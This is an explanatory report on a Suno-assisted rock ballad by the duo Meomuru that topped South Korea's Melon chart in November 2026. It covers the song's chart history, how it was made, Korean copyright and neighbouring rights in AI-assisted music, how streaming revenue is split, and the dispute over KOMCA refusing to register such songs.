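# The AI-assisted song that climbed South Korea's Melon chart, and the dispute over copyright and disclosure

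## The song, its makers and its climb up the Melon chart

"The Adult I Dreamed Of" is a South Korean rock ballad about growing up and finding adult life harder than it looked from childhood. Two professional songwriters, Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk, released it as Meomuru, their joint project. The lead vocal was generated by Suno, a service that produces complete songs, including voices, from lyrics and text prompts. On 14 October 2026 the song was No. 3 on the Top 100 of Melon, one of the country's leading music streaming services, according to The Straits Times' *AI-assisted song climbs South Korean charts as copyright rules struggle*. A month later it was No. 1.

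Kakao Entertainment owns Melon. *AI music tops local chart*, in The Korea Times, called Melon's Top 100 Korea's most closely watched music chart. The Korea Music Copyright Association (KOMCA), the country's largest collector of royalties for lyricists, composers and arrangers, currently accepts no songs made with AI, so the two men earn no songwriting royalties from their hit. Melon puts no AI label on the song. The lack of royalties, the lack of a label and a television prize at the end of November put the song at the centre of a national argument.

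Much of that argument depends on two terms. An AI-assisted song is one that people and generative AI both contributed to, in any proportion. Someone who writes a lyric and leaves everything else to Suno has made one, and so has a band that uses AI for a single backing vocal. A fully AI-generated song, which Koreans call a "one-click" song, comes from prompts with no further human creative work. Melon and its rivals Genie Music and FLO already reject tracks made from prompts alone.

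### How the Top 100 works

Melon announced its current chart in 2021. Bu reports in *Melon to Create Top 100 Chart... First Revamp Since Kakao Entertainment Joined* that half of a song's score comes from its use over the last 24 hours and half from the last hour. Between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m., when few people are listening and a small organised group could swing an hourly count, only the 24-hour figure counts. Melon had scrapped an earlier real-time chart because of ranking manipulation, and a company representative told Bu that the new design was meant to minimise artificial boosting.

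The definition of "use" matters more than the time windows. In 2020 Melon began counting each person only once per song in any 24 hours, according to Bu's *Melon, Chart Aggregation Standard Revised from 1 Hour to 24 Hours*. Soompi's *Melon Makes Major Changes To Chart System* adds that downloads then made up 60% of the score and streams 40%. Both rules were for the chart that preceded the Top 100. *Music Show Information*, a guide for fans of the group XLOV, applies both rules to the current chart, with one play per account in each window. A fan guide is a weak source for a company's method, though its readers have a practical reason to want it to be accurate.

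Suppose, as an invented example, that an idol group has 10,000 fans who each play its single 50 times a day, and a ballad has 60,000 listeners who each play it once. The group leads by 500,000 to 60,000 on raw plays, but the ballad leads by six to one if each person counts once a day. The hourly half of the score can still help the group. If all 10,000 fans play the single every hour, they outnumber the ballad's 2,500 or so hourly listeners by four to one. Download weighting presumably helps the group too, because people who pay for a track they can already stream are mostly devoted fans.

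A song without a fan base can rise if a great many different people keep playing it on ordinary days. Organised fans can still influence the chart. *40년전 시티팝부터 중국 노래까지…숏폼이 바꾼 히트곡 공식* (2026), in the daily Dong-A Ilbo (동아일보), found that repeat listening by fandoms stood out among the songs near the top of Melon. But the Top 100 leaves out likes and follows. Star News Korea (2026) describes it as centred on streaming, in contrast to Melon's Artist Chart, which adds measures of fan activity. The Global-K Chart, which Kakao Entertainment's *‘The Global K-POP Standard’* (2026) announced in June, also combines listening with signs of devotion such as likes. A ballad by an act with no face and no fan club would probably have done worse on either of those charts.

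### From June to November

The song came out on 23 June and drew little attention at first. It spread over the summer as people used it as background music in Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts. On 2 September it reached No. 1 on YouTube's daily chart of popular music videos in Korea, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI-generated ballad conquers Melon chart*.

Songs that succeed in short videos do not automatically succeed on Melon. The Dong-A Ilbo compared the top 50 songs on Melon and on YouTube Shorts one day in February 2026 and found only nine on both lists. The critic Kim Jak-ga told the paper that people on Melon still listen to music for its own sake, while on Shorts a song works more like a tool for making the video. Meomuru's ballad went from success in short videos to success on Melon without television promotion or an established fandom.

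Reports differ on the song's Melon rank in early October. Korea JoongAng Daily puts it at No. 29 by 2 October. 김 (2026), in *“가수도 아닌데 리센느급 인기”…멜론 3위 오른 노래 정체*, a report in the daily Seoul Shinmun, puts it at No. 18 on the same day. The Korea Times' *AI-assisted songs storm Korean music charts* says only that it was in the top 20 in early October. The chart changes every hour and none of the reports gives a time, so No. 29 and No. 18 may both be right. Reports also differ on whether the song reached the top three on 14 or 15 October, probably for the same reason. By then it was also No. 2 on Genie Music and on YouTube Music in Korea.

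The song took another month to climb the last two places. At 5 p.m. on Friday 13 November, 143 days after its release, it passed Rescene's "With" to take first place, according to *사람이 쓴 가사, AI가 부른 노래… 머무르 ‘꿈꾸던…’, 멜론 첫 정상* in the daily Segye Ilbo. It was the first AI-assisted song to top the chart. On Sunday it was still first, ahead of A2O Lite, Rescene and ILLIT, all girl groups with devoted followings. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* reported that it was still first on the afternoon of 20 November.

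The song also did well beyond Melon. A second Segye Ilbo report, *‘찐 가수’ 울린 AI… 지상파 음악프로서 1위*, credits it with first place in seven categories of the Circle Chart, which pools listening data from several platforms. The claim that it achieved a "perfect all-kill" is less well supported. According to Soompi's *AKMU's 'Paradise Of Rumors' Becomes 2nd Song To Achieve Perfect All-Kill* (2026), a song must be No. 1 at the same time on the daily and Top 100 charts of Melon, the daily and real-time charts of Genie and Bugs, and the charts of YouTube Music, VIBE and FLO. It must also top the real-time and weekly rankings of iChart, a site that combines the others. *Ca khúc do AI thể hiện đánh bại TXT, ILLIT*, from the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Gia Lai, credits the song with the feat but gives no date. The claim is plausible, since the song held first place on Melon for a week, but it rests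 on that single mention, whereas several newspapers reported the No. 1 on Melon, down to the hour.

### What the songwriters did and what Suno did

Lee and Choi have written and produced songs together as Glorywave since 2013. Lee also goes by Martin East, and Choi by a stage name that English-language papers spell Beatzalu or Beatjaru. They specialize in emotional ballads and have written for singers such as Hwang Chi-yeul and Kim Jun-su. On 30 November they answered written questions for Korea JoongAng Daily's *The music industry's new virtual reality*, the fullest statement they have given. They recalled "a considerable sense of shock and resistance" when they first encountered AI-generated music. They set up Meomuru as their own project because they hesitated to offer established singers songs that relied heavily on AI, and because they wanted to decide the musical direction themselves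 from start to finish.

Their accounts and the more detailed press reports give roughly this order of work:

1. The duo settled on the subject and the overall direction. They say they spend as much time deciding what kind of song to make as they do on producing it.
2. They wrote the lyrics. 김 (Kim Ji-won) of the entertainment site TenAsia calls these a draft, which leaves room for later changes.
3. They gave the words to Suno, which returned a melody, an arrangement and a sung vocal.
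4. They picked out the passages they liked and moved them into Cubase, a standard program for recording and editing music.
5. There they reworked the melody, the chord progressions and the structure, and fed the result back into Suno to fill the song out.
6. They corrected places where the generated voice pronounced Korean unnaturally, and finished the track.

Steps 4 and 5 are less certain for this song because, in the interview, the duo described using Cubase and returning to Suno when speaking of their next single, released on 26 November. The newspaper wrote that the two songs went through a similar process. For "The Adult I Dreamed Of", The Korea Times reports changes to the melody and chords and corrections to the pronunciation, and Kim reports repeated revision. In *AI, 꿈을 이뤄줄 가능성이 되다*, an opinion column in the Segye Ilbo, 김 reports having heard that the composers sang the melody themselves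 while revising it with the AI. The duo said the song took about a week to produce, not counting planning. The later single took about a month in all, and human musicians played guitar and bass and sang the backing vocals. Lee and Choi mentioned these musicians only when discussing the later single, so this may not apply to the hit.

News outlets give several conflicting accounts of how the song was made. SBS, the broadcaster that gave the song its television prize, reports in *머무르의 '꿈꾸던 어른이 되었나요?' 지상파 음악방송 1위…AI 활용곡으로 첫 1위* that the duo got help from AI with the melody and vocals. The Segye Ilbo reports that they left both to Suno. The table compares the main versions.

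| AI's part in the song | Where the version appears | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vocals | The Straits Times; The Korea Times on 20 November | Meomuru's album notes, in the case of The Straits Times |
| Melody and vocals | SBS; 세계일보 | No source given |
| Melody, arrangement and vocals, with human revision afterwards | The Korea Times, in its explainer on the No. 1; 김 | No source given, but close to what the duo said in their interview |
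| The whole composition and performance | Korea JoongAng Daily, in its report on the No. 1 | The opening lines; the same article goes on to credit the duo with the lyrics |

The account in which AI supplied only the vocals seems to come from an omission in the album notes. Meomuru credited Suno with the voice and themselves with the planning, the lyrics and the direction of the production, but didn't say who wrote the tune. Some readers took that to mean a person had, and The Korea Times even listed "songwriting" among the human tasks. In the interview, however, the duo said they had used Suno "to generate melodies based on the lyrics we had written", which rules out that reading, at least for how they normally work.

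"Composed and sung entirely by AI" overstates the AI's role. In every detailed account, Lee and Choi wrote the lyrics, and in the best ones they also revised the melody and harmony. Even if the phrase refers only to the music and singing, it leaves out those revisions.

The third version is therefore the best supported. People conceived the song and wrote its words, Suno supplied the first melody, the arrangement and the voice, and people then chose among the results and changed them. Nearly all of this comes from the duo, two composers who would like to collect royalties and so have an interest in emphasizing human work. Their account of the revisions should be treated with some care, but their statement that Suno supplied the first melody is more credible because it goes against that interest. A week of work is far more than a click, but the accounts do not establish how much of Suno's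 melody survived the editing.

### Two earlier songs

Meomuru had predecessors in the same year. "Forest of the Heart", by a YouTube creator who goes by Joseon HipHop, came out in May and peaked at No. 89 on the Top 100 and No. 99 on Melon's daily chart, according to The Korea Times' *AI music is already charting. Korea is slow to respond*. Its division of labour looks much like Meomuru's, with a person writing the lyrics and Suno producing the melody and vocals. The song spread by word of mouth, especially among people in their forties. The Segye Ilbo columnist describes Joseon HipHop as someone from the restaurant trade who could not play an instrument, whereas Lee and Choi had spent a decade writing ballads for a living. Two songs are too few to show whether that experience explains the gap between No. 89 and No. 1.

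"GG EZ" by M. Sasuke, also from May, spread instead as a dance challenge on TikTok, Reels and Shorts. Idols including Yeji of ITZY, Shotaro of RIIZE and Jung Kook of BTS joined in. The tune and the moves had caught on before people asked who was singing. One listener quoted in The Korea Times had looked up the singer and "found out it was AI". "The Adult I Dreamed Of" spread without a dance or help from idols. It played in the background of short videos, and viewers then went to a streaming service to hear the whole song.

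### Who listened, and why

Melon figures reported by the Segye Ilbo show that the song's audience was middle-aged by the standards of Korean pop. People in their thirties made up 36% of listeners, those in their forties 30%, those in their twenties 19% and those in their fifties 11%.

The usual explanation for the song's popularity is its lyrics, which describe worries, unknown in childhood, that settle on the shoulders one after another. Many commenters on the YouTube video say they cried, or that life in Seoul is too hard. Kim of TenAsia makes the fullest case for this explanation, comparing the ballad with two songs by human singers that also speak plainly about ordinary life. Hwang Ga-ram's "I Am a Firefly", a song of self-acceptance from October 2024, finished fourth on Melon's annual chart for 2025. A song about quitting one's job, by Soyeon of the group i-dle, topped the main real-time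 charts after its release this September and climbed fastest during the morning commute. Kim argues that the public chose a human story, and that the K-pop industry should ask why it had left that audience to somebody else.

The ages and the comments fit this explanation well, but they also fit a broader shift among Korean listeners, who have been moving towards rock and ballads for a couple of years, whoever sings them. According to industry figures reported in *Older songs are taking over Korea’s streaming charts, data shows* (Lee, 2026), the number of rock songs among the 100 most-streamed rose from 5 to 13 in two years, and the number of ballads rose from 16 to 24. Songs have also climbed late before. KBS's *10년간 역주행 1위 21곡…SG워너비 ‘타임리스’ 6천300일만 정상* (2025) reports that Genie counted 21 songs in ten years that first topped its daily chart more than 30 days after release. The critic Lim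 Hee-yun told KBS that dance challenges and music videos now have their effect on TikTok and YouTube, while the streaming charts favour songs with a clear melody that people can hear every day without tiring of them.

If the lyrics made the song popular, the credit goes to the human part, but if the melody did, much of the credit goes to the part that Suno drafted and the duo revised. Nobody has separated the effects of the lyrics and the melody, and it is hard to see how anyone could from chart data. "Forest of the Heart" suggests that putting a human lyric on a Suno melody doesn't guarantee a hit.

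The Korea Times noted in October that many listeners learned about the AI voice only after they had come to like the song, so curiosity about the voice can hardly account for the song's first months. Curiosity may have helped it climb from No. 3 to No. 1 after newspapers covered the story. But a listener who plays a song once out of curiosity drops out of Melon's count within a day, and the song held first place for a week.

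Some listeners objected when they found out AI had been used. The Seoul Shinmun quoted readers who asked what feeling there could be in a machine's singing, and a larger number who knew and kept listening. The critic Park Hee-a thought both reactions arose because the public can no longer tell such songs from those that people make. Another critic, Jung Min-jae, had expected such a hit because AI had already spread through video, and thought human songwriters would respond by trying to make better music.

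## What Korean law protects in the song and who gets paid

Lee and Choi wrote the lyrics of "The Adult I Dreamed Of", and Suno generated the vocals and a first draft of the tune. Under Korean law, the two men almost certainly own the lyrics and probably hold the rights in the finished recording, but nobody owns the vocals. Who, if anyone, owns the tune depends on how much of it the men rewrote.

### The human-authorship rule

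Under Article 2 of the Copyright Act, a work is a creation that expresses human thoughts or emotions, and an author is a person who creates one. In 2023 the culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission, the public body that runs the official copyright register, applied these definitions to generative AI in a guide, *생성형 AI 저작권 안내서*. According to the guide, whatever an AI generates by itself is not a work, so nobody holds copyright in it, including those who built the AI, own it or typed the prompt. If a person creatively changes, adds to or arranges the output, copyright can cover only that person's part.

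According to the ministry and the Commission, a prompt can itself be a work if it is creative enough. But entering it into an AI usually amounts to supplying an idea or an instruction, so the writer does not become the author of the output. Lee and Choi's lyrics were a prompt. Copyright protects the lyrics as a text, but giving them to Suno did not make the duo the composers of the melody it generated.

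The Commission had decided a similar case in 2022. An applicant prompted an AI with a well-known writer's poem and tried to register the resulting video as a derivative work, a new work based on an existing one, like a film of a novel. The Commission rejected the application a month later because the AI alone had turned the words into pictures. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that turns words into a tune.

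Later guidance leaves people more room. The Korea Copyright Commission's *Guide to Preventing Copyright Disputes Related to Generative AI Outputs* (2025) lists three ways in which a person can become the author of something made with AI:

- The person enters a work of their own as the prompt, and its creativity is still visible in the output.
- The person creatively adds to the output, alters it or removes parts of it.
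- The person creatively selects, arranges or reorganizes the output.

The Commission and the ministry published a companion guide on registration in the same month. *South Korean Copyright Office Issues AI Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says even prompting can count if it involves significant creative decisions and control over the result. The Segye Ilbo reports that Kim Hye-chang, the Commission's head of policy research, told a National Assembly forum on AI music in September 2026 that the first thing to settle is whether AI output is a work at all. One panellist wanted the test to be how far a person had controlled the outcome.

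None of this binds a judge. In *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a guide by Korean lawyers, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no explicit rule or court precedent on whether something an AI made can be a work under copyright law. The ministry told the Korean outlet Dispatch that it is not considering amending the Copyright Act for AI music and that courts must judge the human contribution, according to Kenh14's *Bài hát do AI tạo ra đứng đầu bảng xếp hạng*. Any answer about Meomuru's song is therefore a prediction of how a Korean court would rule, based on officials' guidance and the duo's own account of their work.

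### The song layer by layer

A commercial recording carries both copyright and neighbouring rights. Copyright belongs to the people who wrote the words and music, while neighbouring rights belong to the performers and whoever produces the record. The table shows how both apply to "The Adult I Dreamed Of".

| Layer | Who made it | Right that could exist | Who would hold it | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
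| Lyrics | Lee and Choi | Copyright | Lee and Choi | Very sure |
| Melody | Suno drafted it, the duo revised it | Copyright in the creative revisions | Lee and Choi | Unsure: it depends on how much they changed |
| Arrangement | Suno, with human changes to the chords and probably the structure | Copyright in those changes, or in the way the duo assembled the parts | Lee and Choi | Unsure, and any protection is probably narrow |
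| Voice | Suno, with corrections to the pronunciation | A performer's right, if a person had sung | Nobody | Fairly sure |
| Finished recording | Lee and Choi, using Suno and editing software | A record producer's right | Lee and Choi, or Glorywave as a business | Fairly sure |

Copyright protection is clearest for the lyrics. It arose automatically when Lee and Choi wrote them, and if the two men wrote them jointly, it will last until 70 years after the death of whichever lives longer. Under the ministry's guidance on newspaper articles, a reporter who uses AI for a few sentences or a chart similarly keeps copyright in the parts the reporter wrote. The only real doubt is whether AI wrote any of the lyrics, since the evidence that it didn't comes from the duo.

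The recording is nearly as secure, for a different reason. The Commission describes a record producer as a person who plans a record and takes responsibility for its overall production, and gives the entertainment companies SM and YG as examples. A record here means sound in fixed form. Neither definition includes the requirement of human thoughts and emotions that excludes Suno's output from copyright. Under these definitions, someone who released an album of birdsong would be a record producer even though birdsong has no author.

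The planning and direction that the duo claimed in their album notes are close to what the law requires of a record producer. The holder of a record producer's rights can control copying, distribution and online transmission of the recording, and can claim payment when broadcasters use it. For a record released in June 2026, these rights last until the end of 2096.

The music business already pays producers as if they hold neighbouring rights in songs made with AI. Joseon HipHop, who made "Forest of the Heart" with Suno, earns no copyright royalties from it and is paid only through neighbouring rights as the track's producer, The Korea Times reports. Meomuru's makers likewise receive some income from production and distribution, according to 김's SBS report, *'꿈꾸던 어른이' 2주째 음원차트 정상…저작권료는 0원*. These payments are good evidence of how the industry reads the law, though no court has tested that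 reading. The duo's contract with Suno also matters. The Commission advises users to check an AI service's terms, because these usually determine who owns the output and whether anyone may sell it.

Neither kind of right covers the voice. The Commission's guidance defines a performer as a person, and it treats a voice in itself as neither a work nor a performance. Lee and Choi could argue that they count as performers because the definition includes someone who "conducts, directs, or supervises the performance", and they corrected the generated voice's pronunciation. A court would probably reject that argument, because it is hard to see what they directed if no person performed.

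A singer might still have a claim if a generated voice imitates theirs. Park Tae-yong (2026), in *AI가 만든 음악의 권리는 누구에게 있는가?*, a column in the daily Ilgan Sports, notes that Korean unfair-competition law can stop people from commercially imitating a well-known person's voice without permission. That claim would belong to the imitated singer and would not give Lee and Choi ownership of anything.

### Whether choosing and editing count as composing

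The hard question is whether the melody is protected. SBS reported that the makers said in June that they had composed the song themselves and used AI only for the singing. If that were right, the melody would be an ordinary human work and most of the difficulty would disappear. But the duo's own interview suggests that Suno generated the first melody, so a court would have to examine what they did to that draft.

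They picked passages from what Suno produced and changed the music, and both of these, at least, might count. The legal position differs for each.

Picking passages can create what Korean law calls a compilation, such as a newspaper or an encyclopedia. Its editors hold a right in the choice and order of the contents, even if they wrote none of them. The ministry's guide accepts that a person can hold this right in a compilation of AI output, but each piece stays unprotected.

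This protection is thin for a pop song. Suppose Lee and Choi had Suno generate ten versions, then joined the verse from one to the chorus from another. They might own that combination, but the right would not cover someone who copied only the chorus. It might not help against someone who copied the whole song either, because verses followed by choruses are so common that a court might see little creativity in the order. Their claim would be weaker still if they had chosen one complete version and released it, because that involves taste but hardly any arranging.

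The American case that the ministry's guide describes had a similar outcome. Kristina Kashtanova made an 18-page comic, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The US Copyright Office let her keep protection for the text and for the selection and arrangement of the pictures, but not for the pictures themselves. The same approach would protect the lyrics and assembly of Meomuru, but not whatever Suno composed.

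Changing the notes is more promising, because it can give the duo rights in the melody. How much they own depends on how much they changed. The Commission refuses to register alterations it considers trivial, and the creative part a person added must qualify as a work by itself. Suppose Suno wrote a 32-bar tune. If the duo moved four notes to fit the words better, they would own nothing in the melody. If they wrote a new chorus, they would own the chorus, but nobody would own the verse. If they rewrote the tune until little of the draft remained, they would own all of it. The ministry's guide would treat that last version as an original work rather than a derivative one, because Suno's draft does not count as an earlier work.

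Changes to the chords probably count for less, because copyright protects expression rather than ideas, and common chord progressions are closer to ideas. Correcting the singer's pronunciation would hardly count as a contribution to the melody.

The duo fed their reworked music back into Suno for their next single. If they also did this for "The Adult I Dreamed Of", and their rewrite was substantial, this may be their best argument for authorship. The Commission's 2025 guidance would then treat them as authors to the extent that their own work is still recognizable in the output. The second-hand report that the composers sang the melody while revising it would also help them, since a tune that a person made up and sang is a human creation whatever software later plays it.

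The time Lee and Choi spent would not decide the matter, because someone could spend a week choosing among Suno's outputs without changing a note, while an experienced composer could write a new chorus in ten minutes. Park's column describes a very similar case, in which a composer picks one of dozens of AI melodies and slightly adjusts the chorus. He concludes that there is no agreement on where authorship begins or how to express it as a percentage. He advises musicians to keep their prompts, separate audio tracks and records of every revision. If Lee and Choi kept such files, the files would be better evidence of what they contributed than any interview.

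### Whether others could reuse the tune

If nobody owns part of the melody, anyone may use that part. According to the Commission, arranging, transforming or adapting output that an AI made without human creativity does not infringe the right to make derivative works, because there is no protected work.

Most ways of exploiting the hit would still require permission, even if copyright does not protect the tune. A producer who samples the recording needs the record producer's permission, whoever wrote the tune. A singer who releases a cover with the original words needs permission for the lyrics. The tune's copyright status matters most for uses that involve neither the original recording nor the lyrics, such as a pianist's newly recorded instrumental version or a new recording of the tune with different words.

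If Lee and Choi sued the pianist, they would first have to show that they hold a valid copyright in what the pianist took, which would mean comparing Suno's draft with the finished song bar by bar. As in any other copyright case, they would then have to show that the pianist knew their song, which would be easy because it was a No. 1 hit, and that the two melodies are substantially similar.

The pianist would also be taking a risk. Suno's draft is presumably on the duo's computers, and the public has heard only the finished version, in which human and machine-made bars sound alike. Someone who copies the whole tune, assuming copyright doesn't protect it, may learn in court that a human wrote the chorus. This uncertainty probably gives the melody some practical protection, whatever its legal status.

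The ministry's guide also suggests that the money and effort behind AI output may deserve protection outside copyright law in some cases. It points to Article 750 of the Civil Act, which requires a person who unlawfully harms another to pay damages. Lee and Choi would have to prove that the copying was unlawful, which is difficult when copyright law permits it. Article 750 looks like a fallback for an unusually unfair case, such as a company flooding streaming services with near-identical versions.

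### Owning copyright, registering it and collecting on it

The SBS report says the song earns no copyright royalties because the Copyright Act defines a work as a human creation. That may be true of Suno's melody, but it doesn't explain why Lee and Choi receive nothing for the lyric they wrote. Copyright protects the lyric, but they earn no royalties on it because KOMCA will not collect them.

Copyright exists from the moment a person creates a work, even if the work is never registered. Registering a work that has no copyright does not give it one.

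Registration with the Korea Copyright Commission is an optional public record, useful mainly in a dispute. Courts presume that the registered author is the real one, and the owner can claim a sum fixed by law without proving the actual loss. Applicants who used AI must describe what the AI generated and what they added, and the Commission examines only the human part. SBS reported in March that they must also state how much the AI contributed. An AI cannot be registered as an author or co-author. Registering AI music as one's own composition is a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 30 million won, or both. Under these rules, Lee and Choi could register their lyrics without difficulty, but for the melody they would have to identify their own changes and leave out the rest.

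Songwriters who register a song with KOMCA entrust it to the association so that it can collect the royalties. SBS notes that many do this without registering the work with the Commission. KOMCA makes its members declare whether they used AI, and since March 2025 (except for three weeks in August 2026) it has held back every song declared to involve AI. KOMCA told Star News Korea that the policy is a temporary measure to prevent disputes while legal standards are lacking, and does not deny copyright in AI-assisted works altogether.

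The association was stricter in 2022, when it stopped paying royalties on six songs by an AI composing program on the grounds that AI output could not be a work. That reasoning fits songs that a program composed alone, but it would not justify refusing a lyric by two human writers.

Most songwriters earn little from streaming if KOMCA will not handle their copyright. The Commission's guidance allows rights holders to negotiate a price directly with whoever uses their work, without KOMCA, but a streaming service that carries millions of songs has little reason to negotiate over one lyric.

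### Where 1,000,000 won of streaming revenue goes

The size of the loss depends on how Korea divides streaming money, and the government approves that split. According to Interspace Music's *Korea Sets Its Streaming Split by Ministry Approval*, an article on a music company's site, the platform keeps 35%, the owner of the recording gets 48.25%, the songwriters get 10.5% and the performers get 6.25%.

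Asia Business Daily's *Even Sweeping the World Through Streaming, Only '7 KRW per Song'* confirms the 65:35 division and puts the revenue from one stream at about 7 won, of which creators receive 0.7 won. This agrees with Interspace Music's figure of 10.5%, which would give creators 0.735 won. At 7 won each, about 143,000 streams would bring in 1,000,000 won.

Assume that Glorywave is the record producer, as the account of the work suggests. Ignoring taxes, the song's money would divide like this:

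| Recipient | Share | Amount | What reaches Glorywave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming platform | 35% | 350,000 won | Nothing |
| Record producer | 48.25% | 482,500 won | All of it, less the distributor's fee |
| Authors of words and music | 10.5% | 105,000 won | Nothing, because KOMCA does not collect for the song |
| Performers | 6.25% | 62,500 won | Probably nothing |

The lyricist, composer and arranger would normally split the authors' 105,000 won. *조정치 "노래방서 내 편곡 그대로 써도 저작권료 0원"* (김, 2026), on the news site iNews24, reports that KOMCA's rules give an arranger two-twelfths. *이정문 "음저협, 편곡자에 사용료 전혀 분배 안해…시정해야"* (신, 2026) adds that in the fields where KOMCA pays arrangers nothing, the composer and the lyricist each get one-twelfth more. That implies they normally get five-twelfths each, which would be 43,750 won apiece, with 17,500 won for the arranger.

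The headline figure of zero royalties is true but rather misleading. Glorywave now receives 482,500 won and would receive 587,500 won if KOMCA accepted the whole song, so it loses about 18% of what it could have had. The 43,750 won for the lyrics, the part with the firmest legal basis, would raise its present income by about 9%.

When Lee and Choi do their usual work, writing a ballad for an established singer, and somebody else owns the recording, they can expect at most the authors' share of 105,000 won. With Meomuru they lose that money but keep the record producer's share, which is more than four and a half times as large. They also pay for production, though generating the vocals and instruments presumably costs much less than hiring a singer and band. For composers who mostly write for others, releasing an AI-assisted song themselves can pay better per stream than writing a conventional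 hit, even without songwriting royalties.

Streaming is also where the missing royalties matter least. They matter more in karaoke. The arranger Cho Jung-chi told the National Assembly in October that karaoke tracks copy the original arrangement almost exactly. Because the machine plays a remade backing track instead of the record, the record producer presumably earns nothing from it. Lyricists and composers, however, earned 147 billion won and 148.5 billion won respectively from karaoke rooms and bars between 2016 and 2025, according to figures that the lawmaker Lee Jeong-mun obtained from KOMCA. A rock ballad about the disappointments of adult life is well suited to karaoke, but the duo probably receive nothing when someone sings this one.

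The remaining 62,500 won is the performers' share, which would ordinarily go to the singer and musicians. Suno cannot claim it, because a performer must be a person. Lee and Choi could claim part of it if they played an instrument on the record, but no published account of how they made the song mentions one. The platform might keep the money, the record producer might receive it, or a performers' association might hold it as unclaimed. The Commission's 2025 guidance defines a performer but does not cover records without one. On the duo's November single, the human backing musicians can be paid as performers, but nobody can claim the lead singer's part of the money.

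## The case for registering AI-assisted songs and paying their human authors

Lee Si-ha, a rock musician who became KOMCA's chairman in February 2026, wants the association to collect royalties for songs like "The Adult I Dreamed Of". He complained at a hearing for members on 30 November that writers now have to lie to register a song, according to 고 (2026), in *AI 노래, 하루 9만 곡 쏟아진다… 창작자 73% “AI 썼거나 쓸 것”*. KOMCA puts a song on hold if its writer admits to using AI, and normally registers it if the writer denies it.

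Kim Hyun-sook, who heads a research institute on digital intellectual property, made the same complaint at a National Assembly forum on 27 October. According to the news agency Newspim, she said that honest writers go without royalties while those who keep quiet about using AI can collect them. The daily 스포츠월드 (2026) calls this reverse discrimination. This unfairness is the main argument for registration, and people who disagree about how creative an AI-assisted song can be may still accept that argument.

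### Who gets paid now

KOMCA received 133 applications for songs that their writers declared as AI-assisted, and another 759 a year later. The Korea Times reported in November that KOMCA had registered none of the 892. If the count includes the three weeks in August 2026 when KOMCA accepted such songs, none of these applicants got a song registered even then.

Concealment is harder to count, but the number of declarations looks far too low. KOMCA registered 200,933 new songs in 2025. If the 759 applications come from roughly the same period, writers declared AI on fewer than one song in 250. Yet 46.9% of the members who answered a KOMCA survey in November 2026 said they had used AI to make music. A member who tried Suno once may have written 50 other songs without it, and more members probably use AI now than in 2025. These possibilities could explain some of the difference, but probably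 not all of it.

The state auditor supplied more direct evidence in March 2026. It sampled 8,540 songs by 29 writers who had each entrusted more than 200 works to KOMCA in 2024, and judged that 5,200 of the songs (60.9%) probably involved AI, according to the trade news site Music Business Worldwide (2026). The auditor also found that KOMCA and ten other rights bodies were registering works and paying royalties without checking for AI.

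The audit shows that songs probably made with AI were in KOMCA's catalogue on the same terms as any others. It does not quite prove that liars are getting paid, as supporters of registration sometimes claim. The writers in the sample entrusted their songs in 2024, and KOMCA began requiring a declaration of no AI only in March 2025, so many of them may have hidden nothing. The auditor also chose unusually prolific writers, so the 60.9% figure cannot be applied to the whole membership. KOMCA did acknowledge in March, in a statement reported by SBS, that some writers had made false entries.

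Lee Si-ha also relies on a weaker comparison. New registrations rose 53.8% in 2025 while the number of people joining KOMCA rose only 13.4%, and he asked the hearing whether that could be a coincidence. It could be, at least in part, because most of KOMCA's roughly 65,000 members joined in earlier years and also write songs. As 고 notes, nobody has confirmed a link between the rise and AI.

So the present system penalizes disclosure. That alone doesn't show that KOMCA should pay people who disclose, since it could instead catch those who conceal. Lee Si-ha's answer at the hearing was that if KOMCA cannot stop writers from using AI, it should bring the practice into the open and manage it there. Choi Seung-jae, a law professor at Sejong University, argued at the October forum that the difficulty of calculating exact human and AI shares was no excuse for delaying a standard indefinitely.

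There is also a legal reason to pay the human authors. According to ZDNet Korea, the auditor warned that KOMCA's blanket hold might conflict with the government's guidance, which recognizes copyright in the human part of an AI-assisted work. Catching everyone who lies about using AI would not resolve any such conflict.

### Whether Suno is an instrument

Glorywave wants people to judge music by how its makers created it and how much humans were involved, not simply by whether they used AI. In a written interview with Korea JoongAng Daily, the duo said that how to make music used to be the important question, but what to make now matters just as much. They said that choosing the story, theme and musical direction "remains the responsibility of human creators". They asked for reasonable standards and wide discussion, and did not demand back payment.

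On this view, Suno is a new instrument used by people who know what they want from it. But the duo are already paid as producers for their planning and direction. To claim a songwriter's royalties as well, they need to identify the lyrics and music they wrote, which is easy for the lyrics.

In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's music copyright chief pushes royalties for AI-assisted songs*, Lee Si-ha compares Suno to the arpeggiator, a synthesizer feature that plays a chord's notes one after another, in sequence or at random. He said people found the arpeggiator strange until techno developed around it, and he thinks Suno could give rise to a genre too.

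The comparison fits some uses of Suno well and others badly. A keyboard player who switches on an arpeggiator has already chosen the chord, so the machine only sets the order of the notes. A songwriter who sings a finished tune into Suno and asks for a band behind it is in a similar position. Glorywave says it gave Suno lyrics and got melodies back, which is closer to hiring a composer and then rewriting the composer's draft.

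Lee Si-ha supports registration but is not enthusiastic about AI. He told the newspaper that if he could turn back the clock, he would erase both AI and MIDI, the digital format musicians have used for decades to connect instruments and computers. He believes a good song should work with one voice and a piano. These reservations make his support for registration more credible, though the association he runs would also have more songs to collect royalties for.

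The lawyer Seol Ji-hye, a partner at the firm Hwawoo, put the case in more legal terms at the first National Assembly forum on 22 September. Nobody can ignore that musicians now create with AI, she said, according to the Segye Ilbo. She would admit music in which people took a substantial and leading part in the melody, lyrics, structure or arrangement, but exclude anything that an AI generated from a simple prompt. Her test is almost word for word the one KOMCA had adopted in August, and Newspim noted before the event that she would present a plan for revising the collecting bodies' registration rules. Her speech is therefore better read as the industry's case than as an outside legal opinion.

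### The 0% rule of March 2025

Since 24 March 2025, KOMCA has required anyone registering a song to confirm that only people created it and that AI contributed "0%". KOMCA presented this rule as a stopgap from the start, according to Music Business Worldwide's *South Korea’s largest music copyright collective just banned registration of songs* and Complete Music Update's *Korean collecting society says AI-assisted works cannot be registered* (2025).

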